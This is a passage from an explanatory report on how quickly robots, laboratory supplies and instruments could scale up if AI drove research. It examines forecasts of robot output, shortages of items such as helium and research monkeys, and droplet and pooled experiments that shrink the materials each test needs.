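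Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with Todd about the pace if humans were in charge. He guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about one year if superintelligent AI directed the work and governments waived the rules. He was estimating how much superintelligence would help, and did not model the factories or parts.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that car plants depend on regions of suppliers, and that manufacturers still hand-build many complex machines with fine tolerances. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* similarly estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

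### What today's factories and parts allow

The most detailed study of robot production is an April 2026 Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière. They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became so useful that demand was almost unlimited, while humans still managed the factories.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
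| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot output is growing the fastest, but its trend is the least reliable. Output started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because the machines can't yet do much useful work.

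Denain and Rivière look at wars to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up the growth of output. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each surge, and the ratio between the two.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
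| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The paper treats a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2 as the best guide, leaving out the slowest and fastest wartime cases. It concludes that yearly output of established kinds of robot could double every 10 to 16 months. The wartime cases may be too optimistic, because governments could order whole industries to convert. But they could also be too pessimistic, because replacing much of the world's manual labor would be worth far more than any wartime contract.

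These rates make Todd's five years look difficult. If humanoid output grew 2.8-fold a year, as American fighter plane output did, it would take almost 11 years to get from 16,000 to a billion. At synthetic rubber's growth rate, it would take about seven.

The first parts to run out would be precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including six planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids even if they were used for nothing else. Making a billion humanoids a year would take 2,000 times today's supply. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each.

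Gear makers can expand, though. Reducers have to be accurate to micrometers, rather than the nanometers required for computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison, and labor would not be a serious problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would require 40,000 people, and running them 40,000 to 120,000.

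If the surge came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively, and say more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast growth.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

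The estimates answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Estimate | Who runs production | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, maximum growth | AI and robots | Ideal mix of industries | Whole economy doubles in 9 to 14 months |
| Binder, transition | AI and robots | Today's mix of industries | Utilities double in about 4 years, then in 2 |
| Forethought | AI and robots | First robot-run factories | Robots double in about a year |
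| Todd | People | Converted car factories | A billion robots a year in under 5 years |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligent AI | Converted factories | A billion robots a year in about 1 year |
| Denain and Rivière | People | Today's factories and parts | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year after 3 years |

Automation explains much of the gap. Binder models an economy that can use every machine it makes, whereas a company that doubled its machines today would soon run out of people to operate them. Denain and Rivière leave out the effect of robots building robots because they expect it to matter only after factories have made many capable robots. Their figures are therefore a better guide to the first few years, and Binder's to what might follow.

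The starting mix of industries matters almost as much. Binder's doubling time is about a year with an ideal mix, but the first doubling takes about four years without one, under nearly the same assumptions about technology. The four-year figure is more relevant to how soon a buildout could begin, since no country has the ideal mix.

The remaining difference is between industry averages and particular parts. Binder's tables measure industries in dollars, so a dollar's worth of gear-making capacity counts the same as a dollar's worth of any other capacity in the same industry. This can hide a shortage of one kind of gear that would delay every humanoid but barely change the totals. Such a shortage matters more than the averages over three years, but the averages are probably the better guide over a decade because high prices attract new suppliers.

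Binder finds that the transition model's robot numbers are broadly similar to Epoch AI's for the first few years. This is somewhat reassuring, although the two counts start at different points, one when AI can do every job and the other when humanoids become useful enough to sell in huge numbers.

Some work may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would delay the explosion less than people expect. If humans still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had been automated could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. This assumes that nearly everyone could learn the remaining work, which is doubtful if that work is something like repairing chip-making machines. The 20-fold limit is also a high version of Benjamin Jones's ceiling.

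None of these calculations estimates how likely full automation is. The Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder makes a similar point about economists who predict slow growth, arguing that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

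### What faster growth would mean for laboratories

Laboratories mostly need robotic arms, not humanoids, and manufacturers already make plenty of arms. If each of the 97 robots in Ginkgo's planned laboratory in Washington State has one arm, a year's world production would equip almost 5,900 laboratories of that size. Production of robotic arms has been growing slowly, but the wartime ratios suggest that a surge in demand could double it every 10 to 20 months. A shortage of humanoids would therefore not prevent a large expansion of automated laboratories, although humanoids might help to build them and to clear up spills at night.

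Humanoid robots and industrial arms compete for parts because both use precision reducers in their joints. A rush to make humanoids could raise the price of laboratory arms just when AI systems had the most experiments to run.

Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers at the start of an industrial explosion, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. On Binder's figures, a robot in a factory would earn back its price in six weeks, so a laboratory would have to match that return to get one.

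Research that takes a long time to pay off would have the most trouble attracting investment. If industrial equipment doubled every 14 months, an owner who kept reinvesting would have more than 300 times as much of it after ten years. A drug that took ten years to reach patients would have to offer a better return to attract the same investment. Research on cheaper gears or faster ways to build factories could pay off within months, so private investors would probably fund it first. Medical research might depend more on governments and charities.

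Funding laboratories would slow industrial growth only slightly. If an industrial economy that would otherwise reinvest everything gave laboratories 3 percent of its net output, about the share that research takes today, its doubling time would lengthen from about 14 months to 14 and a half. Laboratories could also grow faster than the economy as a whole, as machinery and metals do in Binder's transition, because they start from a small base. With enough funding, they could expand without waiting four years for electricity output to double.

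For robots and laboratories to multiply quickly, their suppliers would have to grow just as fast. Humanoid makers can buy cameras, batteries and bearings in almost any quantity, but a shortage of gears can still limit them to 500,000 robots a year. A laboratory like Carnegie Mellon's, with more than 80 major instruments, depends on many more specialized suppliers than a humanoid does.

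## Whether instruments, reagents and specialized materials could keep up

Many of a laboratory's suppliers are small industries with few other customers. If the number of laboratories grew tenfold, demand for steel would barely change, but a company that makes electron microscopes would need new factories and many more people who know how to align a microscope's lenses.

Reagents and other supplies pose other problems. Plastic tips for genetic work must be free of stray enzymes that would destroy a sample. Many enzyme mixtures expire within a year or two, which limits how much anyone can stockpile. A drug maker that switches filter brands has to show that the drug stays the same.

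### How much more suppliers would have to make

If laboratories buy a share s of a product, their demand rises k-fold and everyone else's stays the same, then

total demand = 1 − s + s × k

If laboratories buy 20 percent of a product and want ten times as much, total demand rises to 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 times its old level. If they are the only customers, it rises tenfold.

The pandemic gives a rough idea of how fast a specialized supplier can expand. Vaccine makers grow cells in giant single-use plastic bags. Thermo Fisher, one maker of the bags, raised its capacity by 50 percent in 2020 and planned another 50 percent for 2021, according to a Financial Times report summarized by United for Medical Research. The table shows how long a supplier growing 50 percent a year would take to meet a tenfold rise in laboratory demand.

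| Laboratories' share of purchases | Growth in total demand | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.9-fold | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8-fold | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5.5-fold | 4.2 |
| 100% | 10-fold | 5.7 |

Production can grow faster than 50 percent a year. At the wartime growth rate of American synthetic rubber production, a tenfold increase would take only 18 months. But rubber was a single product with government backing, and a laboratory needs hundreds of products.

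Recent shortages show what happens when supply falls behind.

| Supply | Size of shortage | Cause | Recovery | What eased it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipette tips | Laboratories rationed them | Covid tests, blackouts, fires | Months for most tips, longer for some | Rationing, then probably more output and fewer tests |
| Test reagents | Some machines ran at half capacity | Covid tests | Still short after four or five months | Makers switched from other products |
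| Bioreactor bags and filters | Lead times about tripled | Vaccine production | Two to three years | New capacity and new competitors |
| Helium | About 30% of world supply | War in the Middle East | Not over after eight months | Rationing and recycling so far |
| Monkeys in the US | Imports fell over 20% | Chinese export ban | About a year for imports | Other exporting countries |
| Monkeys in China | Price up about fivefold | Aging breeding stock, more drug research | Not over | Rationing by price so far |

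### Tips, reagents and bags

A pipette tip is a small plastic cone that holds a measured drop of liquid, and scientists normally use a new one for every sample. Smithsonian Magazine reported that each Covid test took four tips, at a time when the United States was running millions of tests a day. Georgia Bio's *How blackouts, fires, and a pandemic are driving shortages of pipette tips* reports that power cuts and fires interrupted production just as demand rose, and that the shortage endangered programs that screen newborn babies for deadly conditions. BioPharm International's *Pipette Tip Shortage Hinders Bio/Pharmaceutical Development and Testing* reports that the FDA put tips on its shortage list in December 2020, but that biotech companies could at first stretch their stocks without disrupting their work.

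The scientist interviewed by Herships (2021), in *The U.S. Faces Another Pandemic Shortage, This Time For Lab Equipment*, had robots in her Pittsburgh laboratory, but a lack of basic supplies was still one of her biggest obstacles. Robots can make this problem worse because many accept only pipette tips designed for their model.

One team needed only a few last measurements for a paper when its DNA-copying machine broke, according to M3 India's *Supply shortages hit life science labs*. A half-day job took more than four months because the calibration kit and plates were so slow to arrive.

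Chemicals for Covid tests ran short too. Deccan Herald's *It's like Groundhog Day* reports that some New York researchers ran machines at half capacity while samples piled up. Suppliers responded by moving staff and equipment to Covid products, and the American Society for Microbiology's *Laboratory Supply Shortages Are Impacting COVID-19 and Non-COVID Diagnostic Testing* explains that this left fewer supplies for every other kind of test. Moving production around can solve a shortage of one product, but not a shortage of everything at once, which a large buildout might cause.

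Bags and filters took longer to recover. During the worst period, materials that normally took six weeks to arrive took three to five months, a contractor told BioProcess International. Citeline's *Pandemic Response Strains Global Biopharmaceutical Reactor Capacity* reported that some companies considered testing whether they could safely reuse disposable bioreactors. The shortage eased as established makers expanded and new ones entered the market. BioProcess International's *Post-COVID Supply-Chain Challenges Are Easing, Part 1* found that buyers had kept looking for second suppliers and alternative materials afterward. This is fairly encouraging for the "build more" view, since high demand brought in new producers. But bringing them in took years, and the demand came from one industry making a few kinds of product.

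### Helium

Liquid helium cools the magnets in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machines, which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. Producers get helium mainly as a by-product of natural gas, and nobody can synthesize it. In March 2026 Iran attacked the gas complex in Qatar that supplied about 30 percent of the world's helium. Qatar's energy minister said disruptions could last three to five years, according to Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026).

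Other sources could replace only about half of the lost helium, according to the consultant Phil Kornbluth (The National, *Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports*, 2026). China then temporarily banned helium exports on July 10 (Hsiao, *China's temporary helium export ban*, 2026), and Russia also restricted its exports (Euronews, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*, 2026). By October the spot price had tripled (CBS News, *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*). The United States had no national reserve to draw on because it had sold it in 2024. In November users were still mostly trying to wait out the shortage (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

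Research uses about 10 percent of the world's helium, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). If research demand rose tenfold, research alone would need as much helium as the whole world uses now, and total demand would be 1.9 times its current level. Researchers also have little bargaining power because their share is small, and suppliers put chipmakers and hospitals first when they ration helium. If suppliers served every other customer in full, a 10 percent cut in supply would leave researchers with none.

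The damage from helium shortages has depended on whether laboratories can recycle the gas. In Japan, some laboratories without recycling systems had to shut down instruments, while Chemistry World's *Helium shortages caused by the US–Iran war* reported that British chemistry departments with recovery systems were working normally. The head of physics at UCLA told Physics Today that the university now buys a small fraction of the helium it would have bought five or ten years ago. A new laboratory could install recycling from the start or use mechanically cooled magnets. It would still need helium for the first fill, which is about 2,000 liters for one secondhand NMR machine in Connecticut, and some experiments can't tolerate the vibration of the recycling equipment.

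### Research monkeys

Drug companies test many antibodies and vaccines on long-tailed macaques before giving them to people. Laboratories and testing companies are almost the only buyers, so expanding them tenfold would require ten times as many animals.

When China stopped exporting monkeys in early 2020, American imports fell by more than 20 percent that fiscal year, then recovered the next year as Cambodia, Vietnam and Mauritius sold more. The National Academies' *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (2023) found that in 2021 the federally supported primate centers still had to turn down two thirds of requests for macaques that had never been in a study. Analysts estimated that the price of a monkey at one big supplier rose from about $2,500 in 2019 to $25,000 in 2022, according to Huxiu's *老美生物医药大跃进，竟被猴子卡脖子？* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Huxiu also says that American tariffs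 have added about 40 percent to costs, but this figure is uncertain because buyers and sellers negotiate prices privately. A worldwide expansion couldn't make up for a shortage by importing from other countries, as the United States did.

China now has its own shortage of laboratory monkeys. *20万元一猴难求，猴荒卡住创新药脖子* (Yang, 2026) reports that a monkey cost about 50,000 yuan in early 2025 and 200,000 by July 2026. *实验猴价格居高不下，一只价格飙涨至26万元* (Lin, 2026) reports quotes of up to 260,000 yuan (about $39,000) in November. The usual safety studies for one drug take 58 monkeys, so at that price the animals alone would cost over $2 million. Laboratories can't always buy monkeys even at these prices. In *China's lab monkey prices hit Covid-era highs on new drug R&D demand* (Peng, 2026), a scientist whose laboratory needs 30 to 50 a year said there were often none to buy.

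High prices should encourage breeding, but at first they led farms to sell young animals that they could have kept as breeding stock. By 2023, about 80 percent of breeding females were over eight years old, up from 57 percent in 2020. According to Cailian Press' *实验猴，涨至26万一只* (2026), a farm that keeps back a young female waits six to seven years before her offspring are ready for sale.

Macaques breed slowly. A colony would grow by about 22 percent a year, and take more than 11 years to grow tenfold, if every female had her first infant at five and one a year after that, half the infants were female, no animals died, and no females went to laboratories. *Palantir Cofounder Announces Cruel Plan to Breed Thousands of Lab Monkeys* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that an American company, Safer Human Medicine, has raised $20 million toward breeding about 30,000 macaques. At $25,000 each, that money would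 buy 800 animals, which at the same growth rate would take about 18 years to become 30,000. AI can't make macaques mature faster, though more money or cheaper imports would shorten the wait.

AI is already adding to the demand. Cailian Press and Lin both name laboratory orders from AI drug design as one reason for the shortage.

### Instruments

Thermo Fisher, JEOL and Hitachi make most of the world's transmission electron microscopes, which can show single atoms or the shapes of proteins. The hardest parts to make are the electron source, the detector and the magnetic lenses. A small German company, CEOS, supplies many of the correctors needed for the sharpest images. Chipmakers buy these microscopes too, so laboratories would face more competition for them during a boom in AI chips.

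About half a dozen large companies make mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weighing them. Only Thermo Fisher makes the Orbitrap, a leading design whose central metal electrode must be accurate to about a micrometer. All brands need high-vacuum pumps, which come from a few suppliers. In January 2025 the United States began requiring export licenses for some advanced mass spectrometers, which can prevent a foreign buyer from getting a machine even when one is available.

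DNA sequencers look easier to supply. Illumina, the largest maker, shipped 352 of its biggest model in 2023, and it says each can read more than 20,000 human genomes a year. At full use, those machines alone could read seven million genomes a year. The harder things to supply are probably the enzymes and the flow cells, which are disposable glass slides patterned with billions of tiny wells. Politics also affects this market. China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers in March 2025, though Chinese laboratories could turn to MGI, a domestic maker.

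Liquid-handling robots have the most suppliers of the four, including Hamilton, Tecan and Beckman Coulter. Saram Consulting's *Lab Automation in 2026* (2026) argues that the robots' specifications became similar years ago and that their main weakness is now the driver software that lets other programs control them. Saram sells software advice to laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in this claim. If the report is right, this is one of the few supply problems that AI could solve mostly by writing code.

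Instrument makers rarely publish how many machines they ship or how long buyers wait, so outsiders can't tell how close the factories are to capacity. Even a centrifuge, a relatively simple machine, can be hard to get. During the pandemic, a scientist at the Oklahoma Medical Research Foundation had to borrow an old one because her new one was back-ordered until March 2022, the foundation reported.

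### How over-ordering spreads a shortage

Suppose a laboratory uses 100 boxes of tips a month and delivery takes one month, so it always has 100 boxes on order. If it hears that delivery will take three months, it needs 300 boxes on order to avoid running out, so it orders 300 this month instead of 100. If every laboratory does the same, the factory's orders triple although nobody is using more tips. If the factory can ship only 100 boxes per laboratory each month, it needs three months to fill those orders, so the extra orders cause the delay that the laboratories were preparing for.

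Sensible advice can have this effect. The University of Pittsburgh told staff that most pipette tips from one maker took a week or two to arrive, but that some filter tips took 7 to 11 weeks, and it recommended placing standing orders to "get in line". In China, testing companies are stockpiling monkeys while farms hold animals back, hoping for higher prices. One Yunnan farm that had run out asked a broker for 10,000 monkeys.

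Over-ordering also discourages suppliers from expanding. Sales at Sartorius, a German maker of bags and filters, fell from about €4.2 billion in 2022 to €3.4 billion in 2023, partly because customers were using up stock they had hoarded. After a drop like that, a supplier may hesitate to build a factory for the next boom, especially if AI companies can't promise to keep buying.

### What AI could do about supplies

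A single AI system that ordered for hundreds of laboratories would have no reason to place duplicate orders for the same supplies. It could show suppliers how much the laboratories were actually using, and move stock from one site to another. These gains depend on sharing information, so if rival companies each had their own AI buyer, the systems might instead hoard supplies faster than people do.

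AI could also rewrite a protocol to use whatever is in stock. A battery laboratory can switch materials freely once it has checked that the new one gives the same results. Drug makers have less freedom, although during the pandemic the FDA considered easier reporting for companies that replaced out-of-stock bags, filters and tubing, according to Pink Sheet's *Communication Is Key In Adapting Production To Pandemic Component Supply Disruptions*. Laboratories of all kinds could also make supplies last longer by using less reagent in each test.

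Some laboratories could make their own reagents. Danaher, which owns Beckman Coulter, plans an AI-run laboratory to produce custom antibodies and other molecular tools, according to the German trade site Bionity. Laboratories could also make their own enzymes with the protein-making recipe that GPT-5 improved using Ginkgo's robots. On-site production works best for things that cells or common machines can make from cheap ingredients.

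### What could grow tenfold in a year or two

No published forecast covers all these inputs, so the judgments in this table are inferences from the shortages and the demand calculation. They assume that laboratories have plenty of money and AI planning, but that an industrial explosion has not yet happened.

| Input | Tenfold supply to laboratories in two years? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common chemicals, metals and furnaces | Likely | Laboratories buy a small share |
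| Enzymes and antibodies | Likely for research, less so for medicines | Microbes and cells multiply quickly, but medicines need approval |
| Plastic tips and plates | Possible | Makers can copy molds and machines |
| Liquid-handling robots and sequencers | Possible | Ordinary precision manufacturing, though flow cells are harder |
| Sterile bags and filters | Unlikely | Emergency expansion was about 50% a year |
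| High-end microscopes and mass spectrometers | Unlikely | Few makers, skilled assembly, special parts |
| Helium | No, except through recycling | Output depends on gas fields |
| Research monkeys | No | Breeding takes more than a decade |

The battery laboratory needs mostly things near the top of the table, and could share an electron microscope with many other laboratories. A company developing antibody drugs could expand its early research nearly as fast, but it would then have ten times as many candidates and the same number of monkeys to test them on. It would have to persuade regulators to accept tests on human cells instead. Huxiu reports that the FDA wants to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, and breeding enough monkeys would take longer than that.

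## Making experiments smaller instead of building more laboratories

Shortages of pipette tips, reagents and floor space matter less if each experiment uses less of them. Biologists can already run some tests in droplets too small to see, and can test thousands of genetic changes in a single flask. For experiments like these, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with no new building and few extra supplies.

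Much of this work relies on microfluidics, which fits many tests on a small device by handling very small volumes of liquid in channels or droplets. A well in a laboratory plate might hold 100 microliters, enough for 100,000 droplets of one nanoliter each.

### How a droplet device works

Suppose a biologist has made millions of slightly different versions of an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and wants to find the fastest. Each version sits on the surface of its own yeast cell, and a droplet device tests them in five steps.

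1. *Forming droplets.* A pump pushes water containing the cells through a channel thinner than a hair. Where the channel meets a stream of oil, the oil pinches the water into thousands of droplets a second. A soap-like chemical keeps the droplets from merging.
2. *Adding reagents.* Just before that junction, a second stream of water brings in a chemical that glows once the enzyme has acted on it. Some devices add reagents later, by merging droplets in an electric field.
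3. *Incubating.* The droplets drift through a long tube while the reaction runs. A longer tube gives the reaction more time.
4. *Reading a signal.* The droplets pass a laser in single file, and a detector measures how brightly each one glows.
5. *Sorting.* When a droplet is bright enough, electrodes switch on for an instant and pull it into a separate channel.

The biologist then breaks open the chosen droplets, grows the cells and reads their DNA to learn which versions of the enzyme they carried. This works only if each cell stays in the same droplet as the chemical its enzyme has changed.

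### What shrinking does to waiting time

Small samples can also be faster, because molecules have less distance to cover. A molecule drifting at random through a liquid takes roughly

time = distance² ÷ (2 × D)

where D is the diffusion coefficient, about a billionth of a square meter per second for a small molecule in water.

| Distance | Time to cross |
|---|---|
| 1 centimeter | 14 hours |
| 1 millimeter | 500 seconds |
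| 0.1 millimeters | 5 seconds |
| 0.02 millimeters | 0.2 seconds |

Heat spreads by the same rule, with a different constant. The saving is largest in gels, tissues and solids, because a chemist can speed up mixing in a flask of liquid by stirring it.

Mixing takes up little of the time in many experiments, though. Reactions that make proteins without living cells still take hours in a droplet, and a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes in a flask doesn't divide faster in a smaller container. But a small device can sometimes detect the growth sooner. *Recent Advances in Microfluidic Chip Technology for Laboratory Medicine* (2026) describes software that analyzed videos of bacteria in droplets and detected within about 30 minutes whether an antibiotic had stopped their growth. That is long enough for one or two divisions, while an ordinary test usually runs overnight.

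Changing the organism can save more time than changing the container. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* (Tomkova, Mirossay and Sedlak, 2026) describes a method that puts the gene for a protein into a virus that infects bacteria. The virus can make infectious copies of itself only if the protein does the job the researchers want, so better versions take over without researchers testing each one. In one project, the virus went through about 200 rounds of evolution in eight days, or one every 58 minutes. The method cuts serial time, but it works only for jobs that researchers can tie to the virus's reproduction.

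### Fifty million tests for a few dollars

The best-known demonstration of droplet screening is *Ultrahigh-throughput screening in drop-based microfluidics for directed evolution* (Agresti, Antipov and colleagues, 2010). The researchers tried to improve horseradish peroxidase, an enzyme that was already very fast. They used the five steps above, with droplets of six picoliters (trillionths of a liter), about five minutes of incubation and sorting at 2,000 droplets a second. They compared the cost with an estimate for a robot filling ordinary plates.

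| | Robot (estimated) | Droplets |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 50 million | 50 million |
| Volume of each | 100 microliters | 6 picoliters |
| Time | About 2 years | About 7 hours |
| Pipette tips | $10 million | $0.30 |
| Test chemical | $4.75 million | $0.25 |
| Plates or devices | $520,000 | $1.00 |
| Share of instrument cost | $280,000 | $1.70 |
| Total | About $16 million | About $3 |

The comparison overstates the droplets' advantage. Robots can work with a few microliters instead of 100, and some modern dispensers need no tips. Recursion's robots, at 2.2 million wells a week, could test 50 million in about five months. The droplet figures also leave out wages, the work of making the enzyme variants, and the time the yeast needed to regrow between rounds of sorting. To avoid putting two cells in one droplet, the team usually loaded an average of 0.3 cells per droplet, which leaves about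 74 percent of droplets empty. Even so, the droplets were hundreds of times faster than Recursion's robots would be today, and they used almost no supplies.

Testing large numbers of variants mattered because only about one in 100,000 of the starting variants worked as well as the original enzyme. An earlier team that tested about 10,000 variants in plates had found just one active mutant. After two generations of mutation and sorting, the best enzyme worked 12 times as fast as the original.

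Agresti and colleagues still had to confirm the results by ordinary methods, measuring 184 of the final mutants individually and studying 13 in detail. Droplets made the search thousands of times faster but did not speed up this last step.

### Droplet results from 2025 and 2026

Agresti's device could find only enzymes that make something glow. Chemists have color-changing tests for many more reactions, but color is hard to measure in a small droplet because the light passes through so little liquid. In *Confocal Absorbance‐Activated Droplet Sorting (cAADS) for Enzyme Engineering*, Kaba, Gounel and colleagues (2025) got around this with a microscope that rejects stray light. They sorted 50-picoliter droplets by color at up to 2,600 a second, compared with 300 to 1,500 for earlier color sorters.

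Droplets can also hold different recipes. *AI-driven high-throughput droplet screening of cell-free gene expression* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of protein-making mixture that GPT-5 and Ginkgo worked on. The researchers' device merges a large droplet of the basic mixture with smaller ones containing different additives, and can make about a million merged droplets an hour. A neural network trained on the results helped them cut 12 additives to three. After they adjusted the amounts, the protein cost a quarter as much to make. They started from a standard recipe, so the saving isn't comparable with GPT-5's 40 percent improvement on the best published one.

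The number of droplets greatly overstates how many recipes the team tried. When robots use plates, each well's position identifies its contents, but droplets move around, so each one has to carry a label. Zhu and colleagues made labels from dyes at nine levels of brightness, which gives 729 possible labels with three dyes and 6,561 with four. In their main screen, they took 31,598 readings of only 100 recipes, whereas Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 recipes. Enzyme screening avoids the limit on labels because the gene inside each droplet serves as its label.

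Collecting usable data also takes longer than running the droplets. Nintzel, a protein engineer at Cambridge, writes that her group can test more than a million enzyme reactions in as little as an hour. But the workflow in *AI-Accelerated Biocatalyst Engineering by Rapid Microfluidic Sequence-Function Mapping* takes two weeks to screen tens of thousands of variants and record the DNA of each. Researchers used the data to design an enzyme up to 11 times as efficient as the natural one, and machine learning raised that to 16 times.

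Experiments that need detailed measurements gain much less from being made smaller. *Automated synthetic cell-based screening for designed proteins with emergent functions* (2026) describes an automated droplet system that films how proteins behave over 24 hours. Its first study covered 24 protein designs.

### Many experiments in one flask

In a pooled experiment, researchers tag many genetic changes or compounds, mix them in one vessel and use the tags to separate the results. To find out what 10,000 genes do, a biologist could grow 10,000 dishes of cells and silence one gene in each. In a pooled version, the biologist adds 10,000 kinds of gene-silencing molecule, each with its own tag, to one large batch of cells, so that most cells take up only one. A machine later reads the tag in each cell along with the activity of thousands of other genes, and software averages the readings from cells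 that share a tag.

Xaira Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to develop drugs, lists seven such screens on its *Dataset* page, with 25.6 million cells in total. The largest tested 18,924 genetic changes in colon cancer cells. Together, the screens covered about 91,000 combinations of a genetic change and a cell type or state, averaging about 280 cells each.

Recursion's robots could fill 91,000 wells in about seven hours, so the count alone is not extraordinary. But their cameras record only what the cells look like, and a pooled experiment doesn't need a building full of robots. The pooled data are also limited, because genes are often only partly silenced. In Xaira's kidney cells, the typical target gene lost only 48 percent of its activity, so a gene may seem unimportant only because it was half silenced.

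Results can also change with the state of the cell. Researchers at Gladstone Institutes and other centers silenced nearly 12,800 genes in immune cells from four human donors, at rest and at two times after stimulation. They found that some genes had different effects in resting and stimulated cells, according to ACIR's *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells maps context-specific regulators*. Every extra condition multiplies the number of tests. Illumina plans to turn 20,000 genes up and down in 250 cell types, or 10 million combinations.

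Pooling even works inside animals. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (2026) reports the effects of disabling 1,947 disease-related genes in 7.7 million mouse brain cells. The study used only 74 mice, according to *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (Orelli, 2026). Breeding a separate strain for each gene, the usual approach, would take thousands of mice. But because each mouse carried many different changes in different cells, the method can't show whether losing one particular gene impairs a mouse's memory or shortens its life.

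Drugs are harder to pool than genes because a drug added to a flask reaches every cell. Chemists can attach a different DNA tag to each compound, mix them all with a target protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick and read the remaining tags. This shows which compounds bind to the protein, but not what they do to a cell.

A major use for pooled data is training AI models that could replace some experiments. Biohub, a nonprofit research organization, and its partners have committed $1.8 billion to the effort, according to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026), although more than $500 million of that is federal money already spent on existing data. Progress so far is modest. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained a model on 564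 million cells. On their main measure, it captured 49 percent of the predictable variation in how cells respond, compared with 33 percent for guessing the average response every time.

### What goes wrong in small volumes

A six-picoliter droplet contains very few molecules of anything dilute, so reactions inside it are hard to detect. Agresti's detector was sensitive enough to pick up about 3,500 glowing molecules, but many reactions produce nothing that glows or changes color. Researchers often test enzymes on a similar chemical whose product does. Tomkova and colleagues warn that the winning enzyme may then be good at processing the substitute but no better at the reaction the researchers want.

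*Evaporation and surfaces.* Open wells smaller than about a microliter dry out too quickly to be practical. Surrounding the liquid with oil slows evaporation, but *Directional Control of Droplet Motion via Geometric Gating* (2026) reports that droplets still evaporate at high temperatures, especially near boiling. A six-picoliter droplet also has about 250 times as much surface area for its volume as a 100-microliter drop, so more of its contents can stick to the edge or leak into the oil. Zhu and colleagues' droplets collapsed until the team added two stabilizing chemicals. Fungi grow out of picoliter droplets and make them merge, according to *Strain engineering of Aspergillus species for industrial enzymes bioproduction* (2026), so researchers have to use nanoliter droplets.

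Finding one good droplet in 100,000 requires an extremely accurate sorter. In Kaba and colleagues' test, 58 percent of the droplets contained the active enzyme before sorting and 99 percent did afterward, so sorting raised the ratio of good droplets to bad about 72-fold. If only one droplet in 100,000 were good at the start, the same sorter would give the following results.

| Times sorted | Share of good droplets |
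|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 99.6% |

Agresti and colleagues needed four or five rounds of sorting per generation. Each round loses some good cells. If a sorter keeps 90 percent of them per round, it loses about a third after four rounds, and a variant that started as a single cell may disappear. Repeated sorting also can't correct an error that recurs every time, such as an enzyme that glows for the wrong reason.

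### Moving from small to full scale

A result from a droplet is useful only if it holds in a factory tank, a car or a patient, and size itself can change the result. A reactor made 1,000 times as wide, tall and deep holds a billion times as much liquid and releases a billion times as much heat, but has only a million times as much surface to lose heat through. A reaction that stays cool in a droplet could therefore boil in a tank. Oxygen and nutrients also take longer to reach the middle of a larger tank. The Ginkgo project had a mild version of this problem when its best recipe made ten times as much protein per liter in tubes as in plates.

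Tomkova and colleagues say that keeping enzymes active and stable under industrial conditions is still a central challenge. This is partly because laboratory tests are often much simpler than the industrial process. A company can reduce the risk that an enzyme will fail in production by adding heat, solvents or impurities to the screen, as long as the droplets survive them.

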